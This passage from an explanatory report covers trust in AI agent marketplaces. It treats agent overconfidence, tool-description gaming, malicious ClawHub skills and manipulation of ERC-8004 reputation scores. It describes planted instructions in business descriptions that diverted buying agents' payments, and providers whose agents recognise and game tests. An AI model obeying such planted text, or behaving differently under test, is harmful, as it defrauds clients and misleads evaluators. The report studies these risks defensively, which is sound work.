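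Another group could identify the good system with certainty. That system was right 90% of the time, yet participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. If agents' clients are equally reluctant to delegate, strong providers will get less work and g will be smaller, leaving less money for tests and better models. A planning agent might follow the figures more consistently than a person, so the effect may differ in size when the client is an agent.

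### What the simulations show

Mittal simulated the model and averaged the results over 24 random seeds. The simulation used success rates of 55% and 92% and gave each provider its own cost of investing. Half the providers had invested at the start. With free, unchecked claims, the reliability of the work that clients received fell to 55% within a few rounds, and almost all providers stopped investing. When a false claim cost a provider 1.5 times what the provider gained from it, reliability stayed near 92% and the share of providers investing settled at 58%. Many providers had not invested, but clients could get reliable work because they could recognise the providers that had.

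The 0.58 matches the 0.583 that the equations predict for the costs Mittal assigned. This match shows that the program follows the model, but it is not evidence about real directories, since the simulation involved no language model. Mittal makes this point and calls the size of the effects an artefact of the chosen numbers.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) used language models in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest party ran some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers saw only some of the listings at a time, with the sellers' ratings. When the dishonest party ran three sellers, it took less than 5% of the revenue. When it ran nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model played the buyers, and bids fell from about ten a round to six.

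Trade shrank, as Akerlof's argument predicts, but honest sellers still earned most of the revenue. The visible ratings may help explain this, though Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use them systematically. The experiment does not test Mittal's claim about investment, because the dishonest sellers always sold poor cars and could not choose to improve them.

### Errors along a chain

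Low reliability does more damage when agents delegate to other agents, because independent errors compound along the chain. If five agents in a chain are each right 55% of the time, the final result is correct only about 5% of the time. If each is right 92% of the time, the final result is correct about 66% of the time.

Mittal adds a check after each agent. If an agent succeeds with probability r and the check catches a fraction v of its errors, the success rate of that step becomes:

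r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

With r at 0.92 and half the errors caught, r′ is 0.96, and a chain of five succeeds about 82% of the time, assuming someone repairs each caught error. If the chain instead stops when a check finds an error, the client gets a correct answer 66% of the time, a wrong one 16% of the time and no answer 18% of the time. Checking is still useful, because the client knows the chain failed in that 18% of cases.

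Errors are unlikely to be independent, since similar agents tend to make the same mistakes. This overlap can help a chain. In the extreme case, three agents at 85% that fail on exactly the same contracts give a correct result 85% of the time, instead of 61%. Mittal also states that, however the errors overlap, the chance that the chain fails is at most the sum of the chances that each step fails. For five steps at 96%, that sum is 20%, so the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time.

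Shared errors do more harm to checking. A checker with the same blind spots as the worker will miss many of the worker's mistakes. If it catches 10% of them instead of half, the success rate of the chain of five falls from 82% to about 69%. Shared errors also weaken majority votes. Three independent agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time, but three that make identical mistakes are no better than one. Mittal accepts this objection and describes cross-checking between agents with shared errors as an unsolved problem.

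### Providers that believe their own claims

Mittal's model assumes that each provider knows whether it is strong or weak, but Mittal also describes confident-wrong answers as sincere, "a faithful report of a wrong self-belief". A provider that is wrong about itself differs from Akerlof's car owner, who knows that the car is a lemon.

The argument about free claims still holds despite this objection. Providers will choose the best-paid description whatever they believe about themselves, and a company knows whether it has spent $10 on improvements. The objection weakens the argument about strong providers leaving, because a provider that doesn't know it is strong has less reason to expect better pay elsewhere.

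The second theorem changes more because it relies on weak providers recognizing that a credential would cost them more than it brings in. An overconfident weak provider expects to pass on the first attempt, so it applies anyway. Testing can still screen it out, because its beliefs don't affect how its agent performs. A bond or fine is a weaker deterrent, since the provider doesn't expect to forfeit the bond or pay the fine.

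A company can avoid this mistake by testing its agent on real contracts before it publishes a description. Asking the agent to predict its own success is much cheaper but less accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimates were between 61% and 77%, while the true success rates were between 22% and 35%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates, but they remained too high.

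Models can also underrate themselves. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 easier programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6% of them, but Gemini had predicted 92.9% on average and GPT-5.2 only 63.2%. Fradkin and Krishnan then used the predictions to calculate each model's bid, which was the lowest payment at which it would expect to break even, assuming each failure cost it $2. Each model bid alone against a randomly drawn maximum price. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. A directory that relied on such predictions would send most of the work to the more confident model, even if the other was equally reliable.

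Training may reduce this problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports that rewarding an agent in a text-based environment for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its tasks cut its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Better-calibrated agents would help honest providers write accurate descriptors, but a dishonest provider could still publish a higher figure.

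### Agents that behave differently under test

Screening also works only if an agent performs for clients as it did for the tester. A weak provider could recognise the tester's requests and forward them to a stronger agent. In the 20-contract example, its cost of earning the credential would fall from about $200 to little more than what a strong provider pays. The extra cost c would almost disappear, and the credential would no longer distinguish weak providers from strong ones.

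Clients can make this harder by hiding known-answer tasks among real ones. If the provider can't tell them apart, it has to use the stronger agent for everything. An agent that is right 55% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting five hidden tasks right. But an agent that is right 92% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of the five, so a client that rejects every agent after one mistake will lose many good ones.

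Mittal wants tests to be repeatable, which conflicts with keeping them hidden. Anyone can repeat a public test, but a provider can also prepare its agent for the questions. Hiding the test makes this harder but prevents others from verifying the result. A tester could publish each set of contracts after using it and write a new set for the next round, though this would take more work. Mittal acknowledges that screening is less effective when test sets are private or an agent's results vary from run to run.

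### Brands, trials and contracts

Akerlof listed several institutions that can help keep a market with hidden quality from failing, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Buyers of agents can use some of these already. A law firm can try a summariser for a month on contracts its lawyers are reading anyway. It can also buy from a company whose other products would suffer if the summariser caused a scandal.

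A guarantee can serve as a signal in Spence's sense. A promise to pay $100 for every wrong summary costs a strong provider about $8 per summary and a weak one about $45, if the client finds every error. If the client finds only one in ten, the costs drop to $0.80 and $4.50, and a weak provider may find the promise worth making.

These arrangements can favour established companies. Akerlof warned that institutions which counteract uncertainty about quality can concentrate power, and Mittal similarly argues that reputation systems may entrench early entrants. A new provider has no brand or record, even if its agent is excellent. A known-answer test could help such a provider most, because passing it requires only a good agent.

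The lemons model is least accurate for companies that already have contracts with each other, as many current A2A users appear to. It fits better when a planning agent picks an unfamiliar provider for a two-dollar summary, since neither side would negotiate a contract or go to court over so little money. Cheap tests and shared records would be most useful in that case, if the work can be checked and the provider cannot change its name. Mittal accepts that if either condition fails, a protocol may be unable to solve the problem.

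## How AI agents choose: tool descriptions, a simulated marketplace and the ClawHub skill registry

In Mittal's model, clients who cannot check descriptions learn nothing from them and expect average quality from every provider. In experiments, however, language models often pick the first tool in a list and favour tools with boastful descriptions, so a provider can win work by editing a few words.

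### Rewording a tool's description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 requests from a public benchmark of tool use, each with one suitable tool. They added a copy of that tool, changed only the copy's description, and recorded which of the two the model called with correct inputs. They ran every pair in both orders because position affects the choice. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 called the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

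The table shows how many times GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, called the edited tool for each call to the original.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim of superiority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Claim about the number of users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim about stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.0 |
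| Several changes together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Some of these preferences are reasonable, since an example can help a model call a tool correctly. The claim of superiority had a much larger effect, but it was false because the tools were identical. In a further comparison across ten models, the tool with this claim received correct calls in 81.8% of cases on average and the original in 7.3%. o4-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, was affected most and almost never called the original.

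### Newer models

Seven of those ten models were small open models, and all ten date from 2025 or earlier. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, ran a similar test on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, using ordinary sales praise that makes no checkable claim. Four kinds of praise combined raised a tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised the share by 28 points for nano and about 40 for mini, no more than the praise did. Wang set out the hypotheses and analysis in advance, but the results are provisional until raters finish confirming that the praise contains no factual claims.

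Praise can also lead an agent to choose a tool that cannot do the job. In some pairs, the praised tool had a numerical limit too low for the request, such as a maximum file size of 5 MB for a 300 MB file. Nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised. Wang separated these two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so the difference between them needs a new test.

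Wang also compared remedies. When the listing gave limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, nano chose the adequate tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. In earlier, less controlled trials with five models, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of them. A warning in the agent's instructions clearly affected only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separate fields help only if their contents are true, and Wang did not test fields with false contents.

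Agents also respond to details that look technical. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, had five models choose between equivalent MCP tools. When they renamed one input of an email tool from "to" to "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number rather than an email address. But when a request asked for a copy to be sent to a second person and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool every time. The models used the description well when it showed which tool could do the task, but otherwise they often relied on details unrelated to quality.

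The effect of position is hard to predict. In some of the comparisons by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the first of two tools. In Wang's trials with two neutral listings, the same model chose the first only 21% of the time. A directory therefore can't correct for position with a fixed adjustment, but it can shuffle the list for each search, as Wang recommends.

### Buying and selling in the Magentic Marketplace

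Those experiments ended once the model had picked a tool. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an open-source environment from Microsoft, simulates the whole purchase. Some agents buy for customers, and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A buying agent searches a catalogue, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

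Each customer wanted one to three items, such as a particular dish, and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer:

U = V × F − P

V is the order's value to the customer, which the researchers set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If a dinner averages $20, an $18 dinner that meets every requirement scores $40 − $18 = $22. A $15 dinner without the required outdoor seating scores −$15. The sum of these scores over all customers is "consumer welfare".

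When the environment gave each buying agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

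The clearest bias was towards the first offer received. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% against 13.3%).

These figures don't measure how often a worse offer beat a better one. If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first. But an agent that stops there will miss any better offer that arrives later, and Bansal and colleagues suspect this helps explain why longer lists lowered welfare. If real agents behaved this way, a business could gain more from replying quickly than from improving what it sells.

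The researchers also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, which contained invented awards, made-up customer reviews, alarming claims about competitors or instructions aimed at the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini had some trouble with the instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. The planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business, and invented awards and reviews worked especially well on the two small models.

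An agent can resist an invented award without recognising that it is false. One that ignores every award would do well on this test, but it would also ignore awards that restaurants had really won.

Because Bansal and colleagues invented the businesses, they knew the best purchase for every customer and could measure exactly how far each agent's choices fell short of it, which would be very difficult in a real market. But the simulation can't show how often real businesses lie or how much customers lose as a result. Its agents also kept no records of earlier purchases, so a dishonest business never lost future customers. The score did not include the quality of the cooking, so every restaurant with the right dish, amenities and price counted as equally good. The simulation therefore tests how well agents search and compare, but not how they deal with the hidden differences in quality that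 concerned Akerlof.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. They can extend it with skills (packages of instructions and code) from a public registry called ClawHub. By the end of January 2026, a security researcher named O'Reilly had published a test skill there that promised to help people think like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media, he used a script to add 4,000 to its download count. People who ran the skill saw a harmless message telling them they had fallen for it. O'Reilly told The Stack that the registry did not check for repeat downloads by the same person, and that its design encouraged users to sort skills by popularity.

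Other publishers uploaded malicious skills. Koi Security (2026) examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 were malicious. According to SC Media, those 2,857 were all the skills ClawHub offered at the time. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the finding on 3 February. The Hacker News (2026) adds that 335 of the malicious skills posed as useful ones and told users to install another program first, which was software that steals data from Macs.

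By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi Security had counted 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen from 12% to under 8%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

Other companies got different results. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious. Unit 42, a security research group, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of skills were malicious in the registry's first few weeks.

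| Scan | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first report | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |

The companies looked at different sets of skills and may have used different definitions. Snyk, for example, found a critical security problem in 534 skills (13.4%), but such a problem can result from carelessness rather than malice. The companies also sell security products and benefit from alarming figures. Even at the lowest count, though, a user who installed 20 skills at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

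After the February reports, ClawHub added two automatic scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and began blocking downloads of skills they flagged. In an analysis covering February to May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, one of which was built to get past both scanners. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

These scans look for harmful code and instructions, not poor work. A skill that summarizes contracts can misread one indemnification clause in three and still pass every scan, because nothing in it is malicious. Only a test on real contracts would reveal its mistakes.

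### Downloads and stars

Skills from a single malicious account had almost 7,000 downloads in total, according to OpenSourceMalware, and some were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. It is unclear how many of those downloads were real. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw in ClawHub that let attackers manipulate the download count and push a skill to the top of the rankings.

Popularity has some value as a signal when the count isn't faked. When a skill has thousands of real users, more people can notice theft or a crash and report it. Those reports protect later users if they can see them or the registry acts on them.

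But people download a skill before they know how well it works. The download count includes those who deleted it after one try, and it tends to be higher for skills that have been available longer. It is least useful for detecting the confident but wrong answers that Mittal describes. If 4,000 lawyers download a summariser and none of them notices its mistakes, the count looks the same as it would for an excellent one.

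GitHub stars have similar limits. Users can star a project because they like the idea or want to find it again, without running the code.

Sorting by downloads also makes an early lead grow, since people and agents tend to choose from the top of the list. In Wang's main experiment, the first of two identical tools had a share of the choices 72 percentage points higher than the second. A skill that is slightly ahead could therefore collect most of the new downloads, and its lead would be weak evidence of its quality. An attacker who can falsify the count needs to do so only until real downloads keep the skill at the top.

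### Whether MCP descriptions match the code

When a tool's code is public, anyone can compare it with the tool's description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. Their program collected each tool's description and the relevant code, then asked a language model both whether the two were consistent and whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, the model reviewed the arguments for each and made a final decision. Asking only whether they were consistent would have missed more than half of the real mismatches in a hand-checked sample.

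The program found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, which is 9.9% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description and code. Mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers. The most common fault, in 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description that overstated what the code could do. One tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates instead. About a quarter of the mismatches involved undisclosed side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere.

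The true mismatch rate may be somewhat higher. Reviewers checked 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. If those error rates hold for the whole set, about 13% of the 17,030 tools have a mismatch.

Many of these mismatches could be honest mistakes. Shi and colleagues note that developers may change the code and forget to update the description. A security scanner may miss such a mismatch, since an outdated description is not malicious code. Four existing scanners each flagged between 5 and 50 of the 197 mismatches that the reviewers had confirmed.

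A tool whose description matches its code can still be unreliable. For example, a contract summariser's code might send the text to a language model and return the answer. That code matches the description no matter how often the model is wrong. Checking a description against the code also requires access to the code, which clients of an opaque agent do not have.

### Would more sceptical models solve the problem?

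These may be failings of weak models, and there is some evidence that better ones will learn to ignore boasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to the false claims in the Magentic Marketplace, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected by sales language of the five models in Wang's earlier trials. Li and colleagues switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models they tested, so the same models might choose more carefully in normal use. However, o4-mini reasoned before answering and was still the most easily swayed of ten models.

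How much an agent would gain by disregarding praise completely depends on what providers write. Mittal's model has two providers, whose agents succeed 92% and 55% of the time. Suppose that only the weaker one uses praise. The table assumes that a credulous agent picks the praised provider 96% of the time, as nano did in Wang's test.

| How the client's agent chooses | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
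| Prefers the praised provider | 56.5% |
| Ignores praise and picks at random | 73.5% |
| Knows which provider is better | 92% |

Scepticism adds 17 points here, but it can't add the remaining 18.5, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two providers. If both use the same praise, the credulous agent also picks at random, and scepticism adds nothing. Wang argues that competition leads to this outcome, since each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do.

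When descriptions differ in substance, a sceptical agent can reject a tool whose stated limits are too low, or notice that a description contradicts itself. More disclosure also helps. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) added each tool's level of access to its description. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, then chose a tool with more access than it needed about 19% of the time, down from 38.4%. But this works only if the stated access level is accurate, and a dishonest provider can understate it.

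An agent could also decline to use any provider it can't verify and do the work itself. That protects the client from a bad summary, but it also takes business away from good providers.

Better models help much more when they can examine something besides the description. Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the mismatches in MCP tools, and an OpenClaw assistant helped Koi's researcher find the malicious skills. A capable agent could also run the known-answer tests that Mittal proposes.

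Faghih and colleagues also expect that making models less sensitive to wording would help only partly, because a provider can change a description without changing the tool. They propose giving agents a record of each tool's past behaviour. Other agents would report on the tools, and either a trusted third party or a decentralised system would combine their reports.

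## ERC-8004: a public reputation record and what it contains

ERC-8004 already provides a shared record of the kind Faghih and colleagues propose. It is a draft standard for posting feedback about agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and other blockchains that run the same kind of smart contract. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first version in August 2025. Its registries opened on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, where transactions cost less.

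For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on these three chains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the registered agents offered no service a client could call, and almost none of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent.

### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and records which wallet owns it. A wallet is a blockchain account that its holder controls with a private key. The number links to a registration file with the agent's name, description and addresses, which can include those of its A2A Agent Card or MCP server.

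The reputation registry holds feedback from clients, while the validation registry records checks by third parties. An agent's owner asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator posts a result between 0 and 100. The validator might run the task again, or check a cryptographic proof or one produced by secure hardware.

Suppose a law firm has used the Clause Summariser and wants to rate it. Its feedback record would contain:

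- the agent's number and the firm's wallet address
- a value, such as 90, and its number of decimal places
- up to two tags that name what the value measures, such as "accuracy"
- optionally, the service address the firm used and a link to a longer file, with a hash of that file

The longer file can identify the task and include proof of payment. The firm can later revoke its feedback, but the record stays visible. Anyone can attach a response, so the provider could show that it gave a refund.

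The contract rejects feedback from the agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. QuickNode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, explains that any other wallet can post feedback. The reviewer does not have to show that it has ever used the agent.

ERC-8004 attaches feedback to the agent's number, which the owner can sell. Someone could buy a number with a good record, point it to a cheaper model and keep the record.

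To get a score, a reader gives the contract the agent's number, a list of reviewers and, if it wants, one or two tags. The contract returns the number of matching records and their average:

S = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If four firms rate the summariser's accuracy at 70, 80, 80 and 90, S is 80. The standard has no official score, so a reader who chooses other reviewers or another tag may get a different number.

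The rules for posting feedback loosened as the standard developed. An earlier version on Ethereum's standards site limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required a client to have the agent's signed permission to post one. The deployed version accepts positive and negative values up to 10³⁸ in magnitude and requires no permission.

The permission requirement made it harder for a competitor to post false complaints, because the agent had to accept the competitor as a client first. It did little to stop self-praise, since a dishonest provider would authorise its own fake clients. It also let an agent refuse permission to a client that seemed likely to complain.

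### Why the designers left scoring to others

De Rossi and colleagues argue that in practice A2A works within organisations and assumes that client and provider already trust each other. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and hire each other without that trust. If a marketplace owns its ratings, it can delete them, and a provider that leaves has to rebuild its reputation elsewhere. On a public blockchain, no company can remove an agent or rewrite its history, and any person, agent or smart contract can read the same records.

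The designers expected specialised scoring services, networks of auditors and insurance pools to develop around the records. Ethernal, a software vendor, calls the absence of an official score the standard's most consequential design choice. The choice is well justified, because clients need different amounts of evidence for different tasks. De Rossi and colleagues give the examples of ordering a pizza and making a medical diagnosis. An official formula would also give everyone trying to manipulate scores the same target.

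The ERC-8004 specification states that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are safe. Feedback and validation are supposed to provide evidence of both.

### What people have registered

By 13 May, the three chains had 173,473 registrations. Xiong and colleagues counted how many had a valid registration file that declared at least one service.

| Chain | Registrations | Valid file and a declared service |
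|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% |
| BSC | 90,145 | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% |

That amounts to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. A file counted as valid only if it contained the exact identifier that the standard prescribes. Including services declared in other files raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%. The number of working agents could be lower, because a declared service does not necessarily respond.

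More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no link to a file. On BSC, most registrations had a valid file but declared no service. In total, 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, shared the same description of a trading agent.

Many of these empty entries may be harmless. Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users, and Xiong and colleagues accept that an owner may reserve an identity before having a working agent. The registry does not mark which identities are only reserved, so its total is a poor measure of how many agents a client could hire.

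### What the feedback measures

The reputation registry had about 155,000 records by the same date, including 122,798 on Base, 29,444 on BSC and 3,058 on Ethereum. All the BSC records came from 76 reviewers.

The standard lets developers use any tag and any scale. Under the tag "reachable", a value of 1 usually means yes. Under "revenues", reviewers entered sums that averaged about 1,640. A reader who ignores the tags might average a 1 for being reachable, a 4 out of 5, a 95 out of 100 and $1,640 in revenue, and get a meaningless score of 435.

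Filtering by tag would leave out the revenue, but reviewers use different scales even under the same tag. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" had a median of 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were evidently rating out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or very bad.

Few records contain evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. Both a proof of payment and a link to a task were missing from 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. Many reviewers might have used the agent and left the evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for the kind of transfer made through x402. Agents use this protocol to pay for web requests in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a transfer to anyone, and they had written 5.1% of the feedback.

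This test could miss real clients, because some agents are free and a client may pay with another token, by ordinary transfer or from a different wallet. But about 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file when the study ended. Unless the owner removed the link after the review, a reviewer could not have learned from the registry how to contact those agents.

### How to move a score

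The average of n ratings with mean m is easy to change if values have no realistic limit. To move it to a target τ, an attacker adds one record with this value:

v* = (n + 1)τ − nm

The summariser has four ratings with a mean of 80. One new record with a value of 130 (5 × 90 − 4 × 80) raises the mean to 90, and one with a value of −320 lowers it to 0. Honest ratings offer little protection, because the attacker can use a more extreme value. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and a single record of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to 0.

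If the contract capped values at 100, the attacker would need several records. Adding k ratings of 100 gives a mean of (nm + 100k)/(n + k), which reaches τ when:

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

For the summariser, k = 4 × 10/10 = 4, so adding four ratings of 100 to the original four raises the average to 90. Reaching 99 instead would take 76 such ratings. A cap therefore protects agents with many honest ratings better than those with few, and most agents have few. Xiong and colleagues found that one rating of 100 was enough to bring the median agent to 90.

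The attacker pays only the transaction fee. The table shows the median fee for one record and the cost of the four records that would raise the summariser's output to 90.

| Chain | One record | Four records |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | $0.22 |
| BSC | $0.0042 | $0.017 |
| Base | $0.0027 | $0.011 |

Xiong and colleagues compare these fees with what agents earn. Among Base agents with at least one payment the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of one record. The mean was $16.74. These figures exclude payments made through escrow or to wallets shared by several agents, so the agents may have earned more.

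The $0.70 is money the agent had already received, and a better score might add only a little to it, so the 259 is not the attacker's return. But one record on Base pays for itself if it raises the median agent's income by 0.4%, and four records do so at about 1.5%.

### How far to trust the Sybil figures

A new wallet cannot pay a transaction fee until it receives money, and someone who creates fifty wallets to post fake reviews will often fund them all from the same source. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet, flagged reviewers who shared a first funder, and recalculated each agent's score without the flagged reviewers' feedback.

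| Chain | Reviewers flagged | Feedback flagged | Rated agents left with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 74% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BSC | 59% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 91% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

This method is weak because strangers can share a first funder. When someone buys cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet, the exchange becomes that wallet's first funder. If two unrelated lawyers did this through the same exchange wallet and each rated an agent, the method would flag both. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but exchanges generally pay out from ordinary accounts. They describe no step that removes exchange wallets and give no false-positive rate.

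The error could be large. On Ethereum, the method flagged about 455 of 618 reviewers (74%) as Sybils. If 150 of those were unrelated customers of a few exchanges, the share would fall to 49%.

The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than their funding. On BSC, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all feedback on the chain. They gave the same score, 70, in 73% of those records and posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. The BSC result would therefore hold even if many of the other flagged reviewers were independent.

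On Base, 80 wallets each posted ten ratings, all 100, to ten agents, and 79 of them then made no further transactions. One operator had funded all 80 through a smart contract. The method ignores smart contracts as funders, so it can miss even an obvious group like this. But these wallets wrote only 800 of the 122,798 records on Base, so they do little to confirm the 92.6%. The Ethereum figure is the least certain of the three because so many of its reviewers wrote only a few records.

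Coordinated reviewers may be honest. A monitoring company that regularly tested hundreds of agents from 20 wallets would produce a similar pattern, and a provider promoting its own agents would probably give them scores above 70. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records raised the median score by 9.1 points on BSC but made almost no difference on Base. Whatever the reviewers' motive, a client should count the 20 wallets as one reviewer.

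On Ethereum, the flagged feedback looks more like deliberate promotion. Clients are most likely to hire rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, and 81% of these agents had flagged feedback. Among those that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged records had raised the median score by 15.9 points.

On Base, 770 records declared a proof of payment, and 713 of them (92.6%) came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof means little, because anyone can type anything into the field.

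However, their own tracing matched 669 of the Base records to real transactions, so at least 612 of the 713 flagged records cite a payment that took place. The reviewers may have been real clients whose wallets a platform had funded, in which case the method flagged them wrongly. They may instead have been paying their own agents or citing someone else's payment. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

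### Choosing the reviewers

The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, and the deployed contract returns a feedback summary only if the reader names the reviewers to include. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software library for using the registries, repeats this requirement.

Filtering works for a client that knows which reviewers to trust. If an attacker adds four ratings of 100 to the summariser's record, a client that names the four original law firms still gets a score of 80. Under either formula, the attacker would have to get onto the client's list to change that score.

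But a developer can meet the requirement without filtering, because another registry function returns every reviewer of an agent, and an application can pass the full list to the summary function. According to Xiong and colleagues, most applications do not filter.

Their main reply to the designers is that the proposed defences are not yet in place. The standard relies on other systems to establish which reviewers deserve trust, and those systems have not yet emerged. Filtering by tag does not help when reviewers use the same tag with different scales, and outside scoring services must use the same unreliable records.

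A planning agent considering an unfamiliar summariser would probably not recognise any of its reviewers. To decide which reviewers to trust, the agent would need a reputation record for them, which Sybil identities could also distort.

Xiong and colleagues did not test filtering with a well-chosen list of reviewers, so their results do not show that it fails. They suggest that a client who counted only trusted reviewers would often find no reviews, especially on BSC and Base. That is still better for the client than a false score of 95, because it gives the client a reason to test the agent directly.

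### Repairing the record

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- **Active agents.** Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide identities that fail it from searches.
- **Scales.** Give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, have the contract enforce the range, and add a standard tag for an overall rating.
- **Averaging.** Replace the plain mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values. Limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
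- **Evidence.** Require each record to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least report feedback with and without evidence separately.
- **Cost.** Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it, for example by requiring a deposit or giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.
- **Sybil filtering.** Provide a default filter, including limits on how much all the wallets with one funder can contribute.

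They also advise against combining scores from different chains until each chain's records are sound. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The reviewers on the two chains may have been rating different things, but even then a combined score would not have meant much.

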